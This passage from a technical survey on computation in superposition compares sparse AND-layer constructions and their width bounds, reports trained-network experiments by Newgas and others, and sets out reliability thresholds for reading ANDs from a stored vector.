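When A and B are true, the neurons active at the end of the stage are exactly the set for A ∧ B. When A and C are true, neither of the wanted ANDs is true, but neuron 4 still fires because A and C both connect to it. Averaging over four neurons reduces this error to 1/4, and the final threshold removes it.

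The same weights give an exact answer on all eleven inputs with at most two true features. The construction saves no neurons at this size, since it uses twelve to compute two ANDs.

### How wide the layer has to be

Suppose that every input occurs in two ANDs, so that m = m′, and that every set has r neurons. A given neuron belongs to about m′r/d output channels and therefore connects to about 2m′r/d inputs. With two inputs true, the mean read-off of a false input is 2r/d. The noise in a neuron's total in step 2 then averages

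4m′r²/d².

These errors are all positive, so they don't cancel as they do under random signs. They stay small because most of them are exactly zero. With r of order log m′, keeping the noise below 1/4 takes a width of

d = O(√m′·log m′),

and step 4 leads to a condition of the same order. For a million ANDs and 14 neurons per set, the average noise reaches 1/4 at 56,000 neurons. A working layer needs a margin above that, but still far fewer than a million neurons.

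The paper's abstract gives the width as O(√(m′ log m′)), but its theorems give a larger width, O(√m′·log m′). Only the larger width is consistent with the paper's remark that the construction is within a factor of √(log m′) of optimal.

An unlucky draw of the random sets can produce a layer that fails. With at most two true inputs, there are only about m²/2 cases, so the designer can test them all and redraw the sets if any case fails. A layer that passes is correct on every permitted input, so Adler and Shavit can chain any number of stages without accumulating error or risk of failure.

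### Inputs that occur in many pairs

Output channels work badly for an input that occurs in many ANDs, because it connects to many neurons. If two true inputs occur in t ANDs each, they share about t²r²/d neurons by chance. At t = m′^(1/4), that is about log m′ neurons, roughly as many as a true AND activates. At larger t, the chance overlap exceeds the number of neurons a true AND activates. Adler and Shavit call inputs above this limit heavy and the others light. With a million ANDs, the limit is about 32 per input.

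The construction splits the list of pairs by type and gives each type its own block of neurons. Pairs of light inputs use output channels, as above.

Pairs of heavy inputs use input channels. The list has only 2m′ places for inputs, so fewer than 2m′^(3/4) inputs can be heavy. Each heavy input connects to a given neuron with probability m′^(−1/4), so any two share about log m′ neurons. Up to logarithmic factors, m′^(3/4) is d^1.5, which is also the limit on the number of inputs for the earlier sparse layer, so the older method still works here.

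For a pair with one heavy and one light input, the heavy input again gets its own set of neurons, and the light input connects to a random part of that set. This fails when a heavy input occurs in more than √m′ pairs, because too many light inputs then connect to the same neurons. There are at most √m′ such super-heavy inputs, so each can have its own neurons in the input vector. In the computing block, each super-heavy input connects to a constant fraction of the neurons.

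Two super-heavy inputs that are true together would make a large part of this block fire. One extra neuron detects this case and switches off the whole block through a large negative weight. This removes no correct output, because with only two true inputs, the one AND that could be true belongs to the block for heavy pairs.

### More than two true inputs

Switching off the block makes the network lose a true AND when a third, light input is also true and forms a listed pair with one of the super-heavy inputs.

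Adler and Shavit solve this with pairs of copies of the whole layer. Each input goes at random into one copy of each pair. Given enough pairs, any two true inputs share some copy with no other true input, and that copy computes their AND correctly. Copies with too many true inputs switch off. With s true inputs, the probability that a given two share a copy in a given pair with no other true input is 1/2^(s−1), and the width grows by a factor of order s·2^s·log m.

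The construction needs many neurons even for s = 3. With a million inputs, it takes about 280 copies to bring the expected number of uncovered cases below one, and together they contain millions of neurons. Using one neuron per AND would take fewer. The high count is mainly due to the super-heavy inputs, since most of the other parts work for any fixed number of true inputs.

Some limit on the number of true inputs is probably unavoidable. Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist, pointed out that a single layer that worked on all inputs and was noticeably narrower than m′/log m′ would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture. The conjecture is that finding two perpendicular vectors in a long list of 0/1 vectors takes nearly as long as checking every pair.

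### The two constructions compared

The table sets the circuit construction of Hänni and colleagues beside the thresholding one, with m standing for the number of ANDs per stage.

| | m^(2/3) construction | Thresholding construction |
|---|---|---|
| Width | Õ(m^(2/3)·s²) | O(√m·log m) for s = 2 |
| Cost of a larger s | the factor s² above | a further factor of order s·2^s·log m |
| Neurons per feature | about √(d/s) | about log m for light inputs |
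| How a layer reads a feature | average over its set, with random signs | plain average over its set |
| What each neuron outputs | an integer from −2 to 2 | 0 or 1 |
| Error allowed in a read-off | about √(s/d) after correction | order 1/log m on false features |
| Layers per stage | two | a constant number, or four if each threshold takes two |
| Inputs on which it works | all but a negligible fraction, or all for fixed s | all with at most two true |
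| Inputs that occur in many ANDs | only partly covered by the proof | covered |

Newgas notes that both constructions are sparse and that both sets of error bounds are asymptotic. The formulas are therefore a poor guide to which network is narrower at a given size. At m = 1 million, √m·log m is about 13,800 and m^(2/3) is 10,000. √m·log m becomes smaller only when m exceeds about 24 million. This comparison leaves out the constants in both formulas and the logarithms in the m^(2/3) formula.

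### Counting the possible circuits

Adler and Shavit also prove, by counting functions, that the width can't be much smaller. If changing only the weights of a network lets it compute any of N different functions, the weights must have at least N different settings, which takes at least log₂N bits. The same m′ ANDs can appear at the outputs in m′! orders, so the weights need at least about m′·log₂m′ bits. In a network with a fixed number of d-by-d matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight, d² must then be at least of order m′ log m′, so d must be at least of order √(m′ log m′).

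For a million ANDs, the count is 18.5 million bits. Storing them in two square matrices with 8-bit weights would take at least 1,075 neurons.

The bound also applies to moving m features into a new order, a task that involves no logic. Most of the bits are thus needed to specify which feature goes where. For the same reason, the bound weakens if the order of the outputs doesn't matter. The number of possible functions is then only the number of ways to choose m′ pairs from all m(m−1)/2. If the list contains half of all pairs, for example, the weights need only on the order of m′ bits, without the logarithmic factor.

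Allowing mistakes changes little, provided the test inputs are chosen sensibly. On most inputs with two true features, no listed AND is true, so a network that always outputs zeros would make few mistakes. Adler and Shavit therefore use m′ test inputs, each of which makes exactly one listed AND true. They then select a large family of orderings in which any two differ on more than a fraction 2ε of these inputs. A network that errs on at most a fraction ε is still closer to its intended function than to any other in the family. Its weights thus determine that function, and the count still has order m′ log m′ for any fixed ε below 1/2.

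The construction comes close to this bound in bits as well as in neurons. It has about m′ log²m′ weights, which a variable-length code can store using a constant number of bits per weight on average. With d neurons, it can compute on the order of d²/log²d ANDs, while the bound allows on the order of d²/log d.

### Why a universal layer can be narrower

A universal AND layer computes m(m−1)/2 ANDs with a width of only a power of log m. This does not violate the bound, which is about being able to compute any member of a large family of functions. If the bound applied here, it would require a width of roughly m. Adler and Shavit state explicitly that it sets no minimum for any particular function, and Shi and colleagues describe it in the same way. For a given m, the AND of all pairs is one function, so the weights don't have to encode which function to compute.

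In a universal layer, the read-offs determine the order of the outputs, and they are not part of the layer. So the problem doesn't return, even though the full list of pairs can come out in many orders. The read-offs for the thousand-feature layer described earlier have 12.5 million connections in total. Specifying an arbitrary order for its 499,500 ANDs takes only 8.7 million bits, so the read-offs have ample room to encode it. The bound on parameters holds if the read-offs count as parameters. The bound on neurons doesn't follow, because it assumes square matrices and the read-off matrix has a column for every AND.

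Adler and Shavit acknowledge that the January 2024 algorithm beats their bound on neurons, and explain that its inputs and outputs are not in superposition. This matters only because it changes the shape of the read-off matrix. Their bound on parameters doesn't assume superposition, but giving each output its own coordinate requires a long, narrow matrix instead of a square one. If another layer of d neurons had to use the ANDs, the read-offs would have to fit into a d-by-d matrix, and the earlier limit of about d² selected gates would apply.

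It is also unclear what the bound implies for a trained language model, which computes one function. Adler and Shavit suggest counting the functions that an architecture could learn from different training data. If training on sufficiently different shufflings of an n-word text always produced different functions, the weights would need on the order of n log n bits. They leave this as a conjecture.

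### Where the gap between d^1.5 and d² comes from

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (titled *Linear-Readout Floors and Threshold Recovery for Computation in Superposition* in its first version, from May 2026) offers an explanation of why the two constructions have different limits. Hänni and colleagues rely on approximate linear read-offs between stages, which have an unavoidable error. Adler and Shavit instead apply a threshold, which can recover the boolean values exactly.

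The unavoidable error follows from a short argument. Let M be the m-by-m table whose entry in row i and column j is the read-off of feature i when only feature j is true, scaled so that every diagonal entry is 1. All read-offs come from the same d numbers, so M has rank at most d, and its diagonal adds up to m. For any matrix of rank d, the square of the diagonal sum is at most d times the sum of all squared entries. The squared entries therefore add up to at least m²/d. Subtracting the m diagonal ones leaves an average squared interference of at least

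(m − d)/(d(m − 1)),

or about 1/d when there are many more features than dimensions. Some read-off must then have an error of about 1/√d.

For a fixed s, the error-correction layer of Hänni and colleagues tolerates this minimum only while m is below about d^1.5, the limit found earlier for that layer. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* therefore attributes the d^1.5 scale to the layer's guaranteed tolerance.

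Thresholding a feature at 1/2 works whenever the total interference is below 1/2, so the errors don't have to be small. The paper proves that almost certainly no two of d² random feature vectors have a dot product above 6√(log d/d). Thresholding therefore recovers every input with s true features when s is below about √(d/log d)/12. If the true features are chosen at random, s can be as large as order d/log d. On those inputs, every linear read-off has a typical error of at least order √(s/d).

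This explanation is right about the proof of Hänni and colleagues, but thresholding can't be the whole difference, because their correction neurons also round. The recovery theorem isn't specific to d² features either. The largest dot product grows only with the square root of log m, so thresholding would also recover the features if there were on the order of d³ or d¹⁰ of them. Recovery in the theorem also requires thresholding each feature separately, which takes m ReLUs. A network in superposition can threshold only its d neurons, after each has added up many unthresholded read-offs.

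The size of the sets accounts for the difference better. Suppose that every feature has r neurons with random signs, that s is fixed, and that logarithms don't matter. A false feature shares a neuron with a given true one with probability about r²/d, and the error is then 1/r, so the average squared error is about 1/d. This is the unavoidable minimum, and it doesn't depend on r. But each neuron adds up mr/d read-offs, so the noise in its total is about √(mr)/d. The layer works as long as m is below

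d²/r.

The limit is d^1.5 when r is near √d, as in the construction of Hänni and colleagues, and nearly d² when r is near log m, as in output channels.

The paper's choice of larger sets makes sense because its proof uses only the largest read-off error, ε, as a bound on all of them. For r below √d, ε is about 1/r, which bounds a neuron's noise by √(m/(rd)) and guarantees success only for m below rd. Larger sets raise this limit but lower the other one, d²/r. The two limits are equal at r = √d, where both are d^1.5, so a proof that starts from a uniform error bound can't guarantee success for larger m with layers of this kind.

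The earlier example of a correction layer shows how pessimistic the uniform bound is. With 2 million features and 500 neurons per feature, the layer had a typical noise of 0.06 per neuron. With 50 neurons per feature, it could handle 20 million features at the same noise level, though the largest read-off error would rise from 0.014 to about 0.06. About 99 per cent of the 1,000 read-offs entering a neuron are exactly zero. If all of them had the largest error instead, their sum would have a noise of nearly 2, even with random signs.

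They are exactly zero only because every neuron outside the sets of the true features is exactly zero. Without rounding, small errors would remain on all the neurons and enter every read-off. Reaching nearly d² this way therefore requires thresholding, but also small sets and a proof that counts the wrong read-offs.

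## What networks learn when trained on the task

In all the constructions so far, a designer either chose the weights or drew them at random. Shi and colleagues point out that the proofs don't guarantee that gradient descent, the usual training method, finds such weights. Newgas trained networks on the universal AND task and published the results in 2025, first in the forum post *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* and then in *Compressed Computation*. The trained networks shared neurons among all the pairs, but with dense weights instead of the sparse ones in the first construction.

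### The experiment

The network has one ReLU layer and a trained linear read-off:

y = ReLU(Wv + b), z = Ry + c,

where v is the list of m input bits. The inputs are basis-aligned, so the network is short of neurons but not of input dimensions. Newgas calls this compressed computation, to distinguish it from computing on features that are already in superposition. There is one output for each ordered pair of features, so every AND appears twice. The standard run has m = 100 features, d = 1,000 neurons and s = 3 true features, and its read-off matrix R alone has 10 million weights. Newgas also charts the learned weights at widths from 20 to 10,000 neurons. With 4,950 pairs, that ranges from one neuron for about 250 pairs to two neurons for each pair.

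Each training input has exactly s true features, chosen at random. In the standard run, both features are true in only 3 of the 4,950 pairs, one is true in 291, and neither is true in 4,656. If every pair counted equally, a network that always output zero would have a root-mean-square error of only 0.025. Newgas therefore weighted the loss so that the three cases contribute equally. He also used weight decay, which penalises large weights.

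### Two values for every weight

When few features are true, each neuron's weights settle close to two values. Typical values are 0.1 for about three quarters of the features and −0.25 for the rest, so the average weight is close to zero. Newgas elsewhere describes the split as roughly even. There is no pattern in which features get which value. Neither value is zero, so every neuron responds to every feature and contributes to every AND.

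To explain the read-off for features k and l, Newgas sorts the neurons into four classes by their weights on these two features. The table shows the output of each class when the bias is 0.05 and no other features are true.

| Class | Weights on k and l | Share of neurons | Neither true | Only k true | Only l true | Both true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.1 | 56% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
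| B1 | 0.1, −0.25 | 19% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | −0.25, 0.1 | 19% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | −0.25, −0.25 | 6% | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The signal comes entirely from the ReLU. Without it, the four classes would output 0.25, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.45 when both features are true, and the combination in the last row would be 0.

Newgas reports that the trained read-offs closely match this combination. Each class has the same total weight in it, so neurons in the smaller classes count for more. A class C neuron has nine times the read-off weight of a class A neuron, and a class B neuron has minus three times. Subtracting the average weight from both of a neuron's weights and multiplying the results gives the same proportions, so the trained read-off follows the product rule that also works for normally distributed weights.

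Other combinations of the four classes give the other two-input gates. With three features there are eight classes, enough for any three-input gate, but Newgas notes that the error grows quickly with the number of inputs.

### How the error falls with width

Other true features add interference. With exactly three true features and the values in the table, a neuron outputs 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.35 if all three have weight 0.1 on it. If one of them has weight −0.25 instead, the total is 0, and if two or three do, it is below 0. The neuron therefore fires only when none of the three is in its negative quarter.

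When both features of a pair are true, only class A neurons can fire. They fire when the third true feature also has a positive weight, which happens three quarters of the time. Their average output is 0.2625, so the read-off has to divide by that number to give 1.

If neither feature is true, neurons in all four classes fire with the same probability, 0.75³ = 0.42. The class averages then cancel except for sampling noise. A single neuron's output has a standard deviation of 0.173, and the classes contain d times 9/16, 3/16, 3/16 and 1/16 neurons. Adding the variances of the four averages gives

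0.173² × (16/9 + 16/3 + 16/3 + 16)/d = 0.85/d.

Taking the square root and dividing by 0.2625 gives a typical error of

3.5/√d.

The formula gives 0.11 for 1,000 neurons, 0.035 for 10,000 and 0.78 for 20. More than half of the variance comes from class C, the smallest class. The read-offs therefore can't be accurate at 20 neurons, although Newgas still finds a similar pattern of weights there.

For other values of s, Newgas estimates a variance of order s²/d, and so an error of order s/√d. This is the same rate as for normally distributed weights. To derive the estimate, Newgas treats the other features as independent noise and assumes that the ReLU changes the variance by a constant factor. It is unclear from the forum post whether the measured losses follow the formula.

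At s = 10 and above, some networks, mainly those with no more neurons than features, do not compute ANDs. Some learn to output roughly 0.4(x + y) for features x and y. This multiple of x + y has the lowest loss under Newgas's weighting, but the output is off by 0.4 when one feature is true and by 0.2 when both are. These networks use a linear approximation because the ReLU signal is too noisy to be useful.

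### Why training passes over the sparse layer

Newgas compares the learned dense circuit with the sparse random-subset layer analytically. The sparse layer has a variance of order s/(√d·log²m), so the dense circuit should be better when s is below √d/log²m. But this rule doesn't explain the standard run, where three features are true and the limit is only 1.5. At that size, the sparse layer's formula also gives a connection probability of 0.67, so the layer would hardly be sparse.

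Calculating the errors directly makes a better comparison. The next table lists root-mean-square errors for 1,000 neurons and 100 features, three of which are true. The sparse layer has a connection probability of 0.1, which is close to its best value and gives each pair of features 10 neurons on average.

| The pair's own features | Random subsets, averaging read-off | Two-valued weights |
|---|---|---|
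| both true | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| one true | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| neither true | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| all three cases, weighted equally | 0.16 | 0.07 |

The sparse layer is more accurate when neither feature is true, which is by far the most common case, but much less accurate in the other two cases. Its biggest problem is that a pair with one true feature reads 0.2 on average instead of 0. An averaging read-off can't subtract this interference, so the designer has to limit it by keeping connections sparse. A trained read-off can give some neurons negative weights to cancel the interference, so connections can be dense and each read-off can average over all 1,000 neurons instead of about 10.

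The weighting of the loss may also explain the uneven split between the two weight values, which Newgas says in the comments is advantageous for an unknown reason. For neurons like those above, moving from an even split to three quarters of the weights positive raises the squared error from 7/d to 12.3/d when neither feature is true, but lowers it from 6/d to 3.1/d when one is true and from 4/d to 0.6/d when both are. If the three cases are weighted equally, the total error falls from 17/d to 16/d. The total would be lowest, at about 14.3/d, with 64 per cent of the weights positive.

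With 5,000 neurons, the network could use one neuron per pair and make no error, which would be better than either of these solutions. Newgas found no sign of this arrangement and attributes its absence to weight decay, which favours spreading a computation over many small weights. A rough calculation supports this explanation. When each network is scaled to minimise its penalty and biases are left out, the squared weights of the dense circuit add up to about a third of those of the layer with one neuron per pair. Training without weight decay would test whether the penalty is responsible.

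### Is the circuit just a random layer?

The learned weights have no discernible pattern beyond their two values, and every AND can also be read from an untrained layer. Newgas therefore considers whether the network has embedded its inputs at random and found good read-offs. To check, he froze the first layer at uniformly distributed random values and trained only the read-offs. The read-offs followed a similar pattern, which he shows for a layer of 10,000 neurons.

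Newgas charts the losses but describes the difference only in general terms, saying that the frozen layer has a similar loss, "just worse by a constant factor". When a commenter mentioned that Hänni and colleagues had already published a dense construction with normally distributed weights, Newgas replied that the choice between normal, uniform and two-valued weights probably makes little difference. He suggested that two-valued weights have an advantage because every neuron contributes fully to every output, whereas some normally distributed weights are close to zero.

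When three features are true, the ANDs account for a calculated 24 per cent of the variation in output across neurons in the two-valued layer above, compared with 16 per cent in the random layer with normal weights. Normal weights vary in size as well as in sign, so some of the output depends on the squares of individual weights, which carry no information about pairs. At equal width, the two-valued layer's error on pairs with neither feature true is about a fifth smaller.

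Newgas largely accepts the random-embedding interpretation. He doesn't expect such clean two-valued weights outside toy models, and they already became less clean when he mixed inputs with different numbers of true features. On this interpretation, the main finding is that mixing sparse features helps a network compute with them even when it doesn't need to store them in few dimensions. Training adjusts the two weight values, their proportions and the bias, but apparently not which features get which value. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training can produce an accurate shared layer, but weaker evidence that it discovers a specific circuit.

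The learned circuit also bears on Marks's puzzle about probes, because an XOR is fainter in it than a single feature. In Newgas's example, the weight vector that reads an XOR is about 3.5 times as long, counting every neuron, so a probe that penalises large weights should rely mainly on the feature. (The printed formula for reading the first feature actually gives the second, but by symmetry the argument still holds.)

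### Learned and hand-built codes

A related line of work trains networks to compute more ReLUs than they have neurons. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to output the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs between −1 and 1. The network had a lower loss than one that computes 50 of the outputs perfectly and ignores the rest, apparently because it was computing in superposition. But Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a connection that carried the inputs past the neurons and mixed small amounts of other features into each output. The advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing.

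In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the connection. With squared error, the network still learned half of the features and ignored the others. When they changed the loss to the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, it learned all 100 about equally well. The other exponents they tried above 2, from 2.5 to 8, had the same effect.

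This network's weights are much closer to those of the random-subset layer than the weights in Newgas's experiment are. Each feature has large positive weights, about 0.34, on 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and about −0.02 on the rest. Each neuron has large weights for 10 to 12 features. The output weights nearly invert the input weights. To test whether the network identifies a feature by its set of neurons, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activations onto another feature's neurons. The strongest output then switched to the second feature for every pair of features whose sets of neurons were the same size.

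They also built networks by hand using three numbers: one input weight for neurons in a feature's set, one for the other neurons, and an output scale. The table gives these networks' losses relative to the trained network's. Because the loss uses the fourth power of the error, the last column gives the fourth root of each loss ratio, which is the ratio between typical errors.

| Network | Loss | Typical error |
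|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 1 | 1 |
| Trained network's sets, three numbers | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| Evenly shared sets of 5 neurons, overlaps reduced | 1.12 | 1.03 |
| Random sets of 5 neurons, overlaps reduced | 1.36 | 1.08 |
| Random sets of 5 neurons | 1.90 | 1.17 |
| Half the features computed, the rest ignored | 28 | 2.3 |
| Random network | 56 | 2.7 |

Plain random sets come within 17 per cent of the trained network's typical error, and designed sets with small overlaps come within 3 per cent. So it matters little which neurons belong to which feature, as long as the sets overlap evenly. But a random network, which lacks such sets, does worse than one that ignores half the features, so training the first layer makes a large difference in this task.

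The two experiments differ in task, loss and width, so we can't tell from them which of these leads to sparse weights. The ReLU network has one output per feature and computes no ANDs. Gibson (2026), whose work Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim discuss, also found binary codes in a trained one-layer network that identifies which of its inputs are active.

Networks trained on particular ANDs provide a closer comparison. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) analyses small trained networks from their weight matrices, without looking at activations. According to Shi and colleagues, the signs of the weights in networks trained on formulas of pairwise ANDs show the output-channel pattern, in which the two inputs of an AND connect to the same set of neurons. This makes sense because a network that needs only certain ANDs can give each its own set of neurons, whereas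 Newgas's network had to make all 4,950 available.

### What remains untested

Newgas didn't train networks on features in superposition or on noisy inputs, and he lists both as future work. He also didn't train on a subset of the pairs, which would be closer to what a circuit stage needs. His networks have a single ReLU layer, so the experiments don't show whether training would find AND layers that can feed one another, or anything like an error-correction layer between them.

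The ReLU experiments leave the same gaps. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a version whose inputs lie along random directions, and it learned the same solution. But the inputs weren't in superposition, because the space had 1,000 dimensions for only 100 features. LessWrong's *Comp-In-Sup*, a list of forum posts on computation in superposition that runs to July 2026, includes no replication of Newgas's experiment.

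## Exact widths for reading ANDs from one stored vector

The published widths of the earlier constructions are only growth rates. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, study a simpler task for which they can work out the constants too. One vector stores m features in superposition, and a separate unit for each pair of features reads that pair's AND from it. The question is how many dimensions the vector needs. (Their October paper also carries the title *The Ball and the Box*, after two shapes in its argument.)

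Here d is the dimension of the stored vector, not the number of units that read it. There is one unit per pair of features, so a million features need about 500 billion units. A threshold of a few thousand dimensions means that a vector of that size holds enough information, in a simple enough form, for each unit to read the AND of its pair. This is different from computing every AND with a few thousand neurons, as in the constructions that share neurons among gates.

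### Noise and margins

Each feature vector has d independent, normally distributed entries with mean 0 and variance 1/d, which makes its length close to 1. Exactly s features are true, and every set of s features is equally likely. The stored vector a is the sum of the true features' vectors. The unit for features k and l adds their two read-offs and outputs 1 if

φₖ·a + φₗ·a > θ,

and 0 otherwise. The simplest choice of the bias θ is 3/2.

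The read-off of a false feature is pure interference. Its vector has nothing to do with a, so the dot product is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance |a|²/d. Since |a|² is about s, the noise has a standard deviation of

σ = √(s/d).

The read-off for a true feature is about 1, with nearly the same noise. Li and colleagues also derive the exact joint distribution of all m read-offs. Once a is fixed, the false features' read-offs are independent of each other and of the true ones. The true features' read-offs depend on each other only because they must add up to |a|².

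Without noise, a pair's score would be the number of its features that are true. With the threshold at θ = 3/2, the score can be off by up to 1/2 without causing an error if one or both features are true, and by up to 3/2 if neither is. Most pairs have no true feature, but their wider margin makes errors less likely. Most errors come from the s(m − s) pairs with exactly one true feature. With a million features, 20 of them true, there are about 20 million such pairs and only 190 with both features true.

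### Two standards of success

One standard requires the expected number of wrong outputs per input to tend to zero. An expected count is the sum of the individual error probabilities, so it makes no difference whether the gates fail together or separately. The largest of N independent normal values is typically about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. A score adds two read-offs, so its noise is √2·σ, and N = s(m − s) scores have a margin of 1/2. The expected count therefore vanishes once √(2 log N) × √(2s/d) is below 1/2, or

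d > 16·s·log N.

The other standard, which Li and colleagues call reliability, requires the probability that every output is correct to tend to 1. This is easier to meet because the gates share read-offs. The 20 million scores in the example combine just 20 true read-offs with 999,980 false ones, and the highest score is the sum of the largest of each kind. In terms of

λ₁ = √(2 log s) and λ₀ = √(2 log(m − s)),

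the highest score exceeds 1 by about (λ₁ + λ₀)σ. Keeping this below 1/2 requires

d > 4s(λ₁ + λ₀)².

In the same notation, the expected-count threshold is 8s(λ₁² + λ₀²), which is up to twice as large.

The difference comes from rare inputs on which many gates fail at once. At d = 4,750, for example, σ is 0.065, and a pair with one true feature gives the wrong output if its two read-offs are together at least 7.7σ too high. A single gate is most likely to fail with each read-off about 3.85σ too high. But there are only 20 true features, so one of them reads that high on just one or two inputs in a thousand. When it does, about 60 of the million false features also read at least 3.85σ too high, and each forms a failing pair with it. These inputs raise the expected count considerably but hardly affect the probability of a perfect output.

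Li and colleagues describe this geometrically. They represent each pair with one true feature as a point whose coordinates are the noise in its true and false read-offs, in units of σ. If the pairs were independent, their points would fill a disc (a ball in higher dimensions) of radius √(λ₁² + λ₀²), which is 5.8 in the example. Shared read-offs instead confine the points to a rectangular box that extends 2.45 from the centre along one axis and 5.26 along the other. The box fits inside the disc and touches it at the corners. A gate fails when the sum of its coordinates is too large. The largest sum is 8.2 in the disc and 7.7 in the box, and the required dimension is proportional to the square of this sum.

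### Four thresholds

Moving the bias away from 3/2 reduces the width much more than relaxing the standard does. A pair with one true feature has a margin of θ − 1, and a pair with both true has a margin of 2 − θ, so the two margins always add up to 1. There are far fewer pairs of the second kind and their extremes are smaller, so they need less room. For reliability, the lowest score among them is about 2 − 2λ₁σ, the sum of the two smallest true read-offs. The conditions are then

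θ − 1 > (λ₁ + λ₀)σ and 2 − θ > 2λ₁σ.

Adding the two inequalities gives 1 > (3λ₁ + λ₀)σ, and some bias satisfies both whenever this holds. The same method gives the best bias for the expected count.

| Standard | Bias | Threshold for d | Limit when log s is small beside log m | m = 1,000,000, s = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected errors vanish | 3/2 | 8s(λ₁² + λ₀²) | 16·s·log m | 5,380 |
| No error, with high probability | 3/2 | 4s(λ₁ + λ₀)² | 8·s·log m | 4,750 |
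| Expected errors vanish | optimised | 2s(√2·λ₁ + √(λ₁² + λ₀²))² | 4·s·log m | 3,430 |
| No error, with high probability | optimised | s(3λ₁ + λ₀)² | 2·s·log m | 3,180 |

In the example, the optimised biases are 1.63 for the expected count and 1.61 for reliability. This small change lowers the required dimension by about a third. In the limit, optimising the bias lowers the required dimension by a factor of four under either standard.

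The limiting formulas are far too low at this size. The last gives 553 dimensions instead of 3,180, because log s (3.0) isn't small enough relative to log m (13.8) to ignore. At the opposite extreme, where log s is nearly as large as log m, all four thresholds approach 32·s·log s, so the choice of standard and bias makes no difference to first order.

The full formulas are also approximations, since Li and colleagues prove them for s tending to infinity. Their exact error probability for one gate lets us check the formulas at s = 20. The expected number of errors among the 500 billion outputs is about 0.16 at 5,380 dimensions with a bias of 3/2, and about 0.25 at 3,430 dimensions with the optimised bias.

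Recovering the features takes fewer dimensions than computing their ANDs directly. A threshold on each separate read-off recovers all the features reliably once d exceeds s(λ₁ + λ₀)², or about 1,190 in the example. A network could do this first and compute exact ANDs afterwards, but it would need an extra layer with one unit per feature. An OR gate needs more dimensions than an AND gate because it has to distinguish pairs with one true feature from pairs with none. The most extreme scores among pairs with none combine the read-offs of two false features. With an optimised bias, the OR gate is reliable once d exceeds s(λ₁ + 3λ₀)², or about 6,640.

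### Simulations

Li and colleagues tested the thresholds on simulated inputs. They used the exact distribution of the read-offs to draw the true read-offs and the few most extreme false ones without constructing any feature vectors. Their main case had 1,024 true features out of 1,024⁴ (about 1.1 trillion), with 4,096 random draws at each width. They also checked this method against fully constructed feature vectors at a small size (40 features, 8 of them true, in 100 dimensions), and the distributions matched closely.

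At finite sizes, they replace λ₁ and λ₀ with exact normal quantiles, the values that a normal variable exceeds with probability 1/s and 1/(m − s) respectively. With an optimised bias, this lowers the reliability threshold in the main case from about 355,000 dimensions to 273,387. The table shows results around this corrected threshold.

| Dimensions | Relative to the threshold | Draws without any error | Expected errors per draw |
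|---|---|---|---|
| 164,032 | 0.60 | 0% | 2.5 million |
| 273,387 | 1.00 | 15.5% | 427 |
| 328,064 | 1.20 | 82.5% | 6.7 |
| 369,072 | 1.35 | 97.3% | 0.33 |
| 410,081 | 1.50 | 99.8% | 0.018 |

The theory predicts a success rate of 15.4 per cent at the threshold, and the simulated rate was 15.5. For 64 and 256 true features, the simulated rates were 14.3 and 13.9 per cent, compared with predictions of 15.5 and 15.4. The formula therefore locates the transition well, but the transition is gradual even at this size, and nearly perfect reliability requires about 50 per cent more dimensions than the threshold. For a million features with 20 true, using the exact quantiles lowers the reliability thresholds from 4,750 and 3,180 to about 3,280 and 1,880. The theory suggests that the layer would still fail on most inputs at these lower widths.

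The bias had an equally clear effect. At 369,072 dimensions, the output was perfect on 3,984 of the 4,096 draws with the bias optimised for reliability, on 3,912 with the bias optimised for the expected count, and on only 2 with a bias of 3/2.

Further simulations with a bias of 3/2 showed the gap between the two standards. With 1.1 trillion features and 1.2 times the corrected threshold for that bias, 3,922 of 4,096 draws had no errors, but the expected number of errors was still 2.26. The draws that fail must therefore average about 53 wrong outputs each. In the most extreme test, m was 1,024⁶⁴, a number with 193 digits. At 1.5 times the threshold, all 4,096 draws were correct, although the expected number of errors was 2.8 × 10¹⁹. Averaging the errors in that sample would give zero, so Li and colleagues calculate expected counts from the exact error probabilities.

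Average accuracy is even less informative. In the first table row with any successes, 85 per cent of draws have at least one error, but the expected fraction of wrong outputs is only 7 × 10⁻²². For that fraction to approach zero, d only has to grow faster than s, however many features there are. A trained network with a low average loss on the AND task may therefore still make at least one mistake on most inputs.

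### Random and worst-case inputs

Someone who knows the feature vectors can pick a much worse input than a random one. In the example with 3,180 dimensions, they could attack the gate for features 1 and 2 by making feature 1 true, leaving feature 2 false, and choosing the other 19 true features from the million so that their vectors align as closely as possible with φ₁ + φ₂. Each of those 19 adds about 0.11 to the gate's score, and together they raise it from 1 to about 3.1, far above any sensible bias. Keeping the score below a bias of 3/2 under this attack would take about 55,000 dimensions.

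Interference chosen in this way grows in proportion to s, rather than as √s like random interference. Li and colleagues show that, when the bias is 3/2 and log s is small compared with log m, being correct on every input with at most s true features requires a width of order s²·log m, compared with s·log m for random inputs. The guarantees for the earlier ReLU layers that cover every permitted input therefore differ in kind from these thresholds.

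Better feature vectors wouldn't remove most of this extra width, at least for reading single features. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, allow any choice of feature vectors and read-off vectors, and require a small error on every input with at most s nonzero features. They show that a width of order s²·log m is enough with random vectors, and that no choice of vectors works below order s²·log(m/s)/log s.

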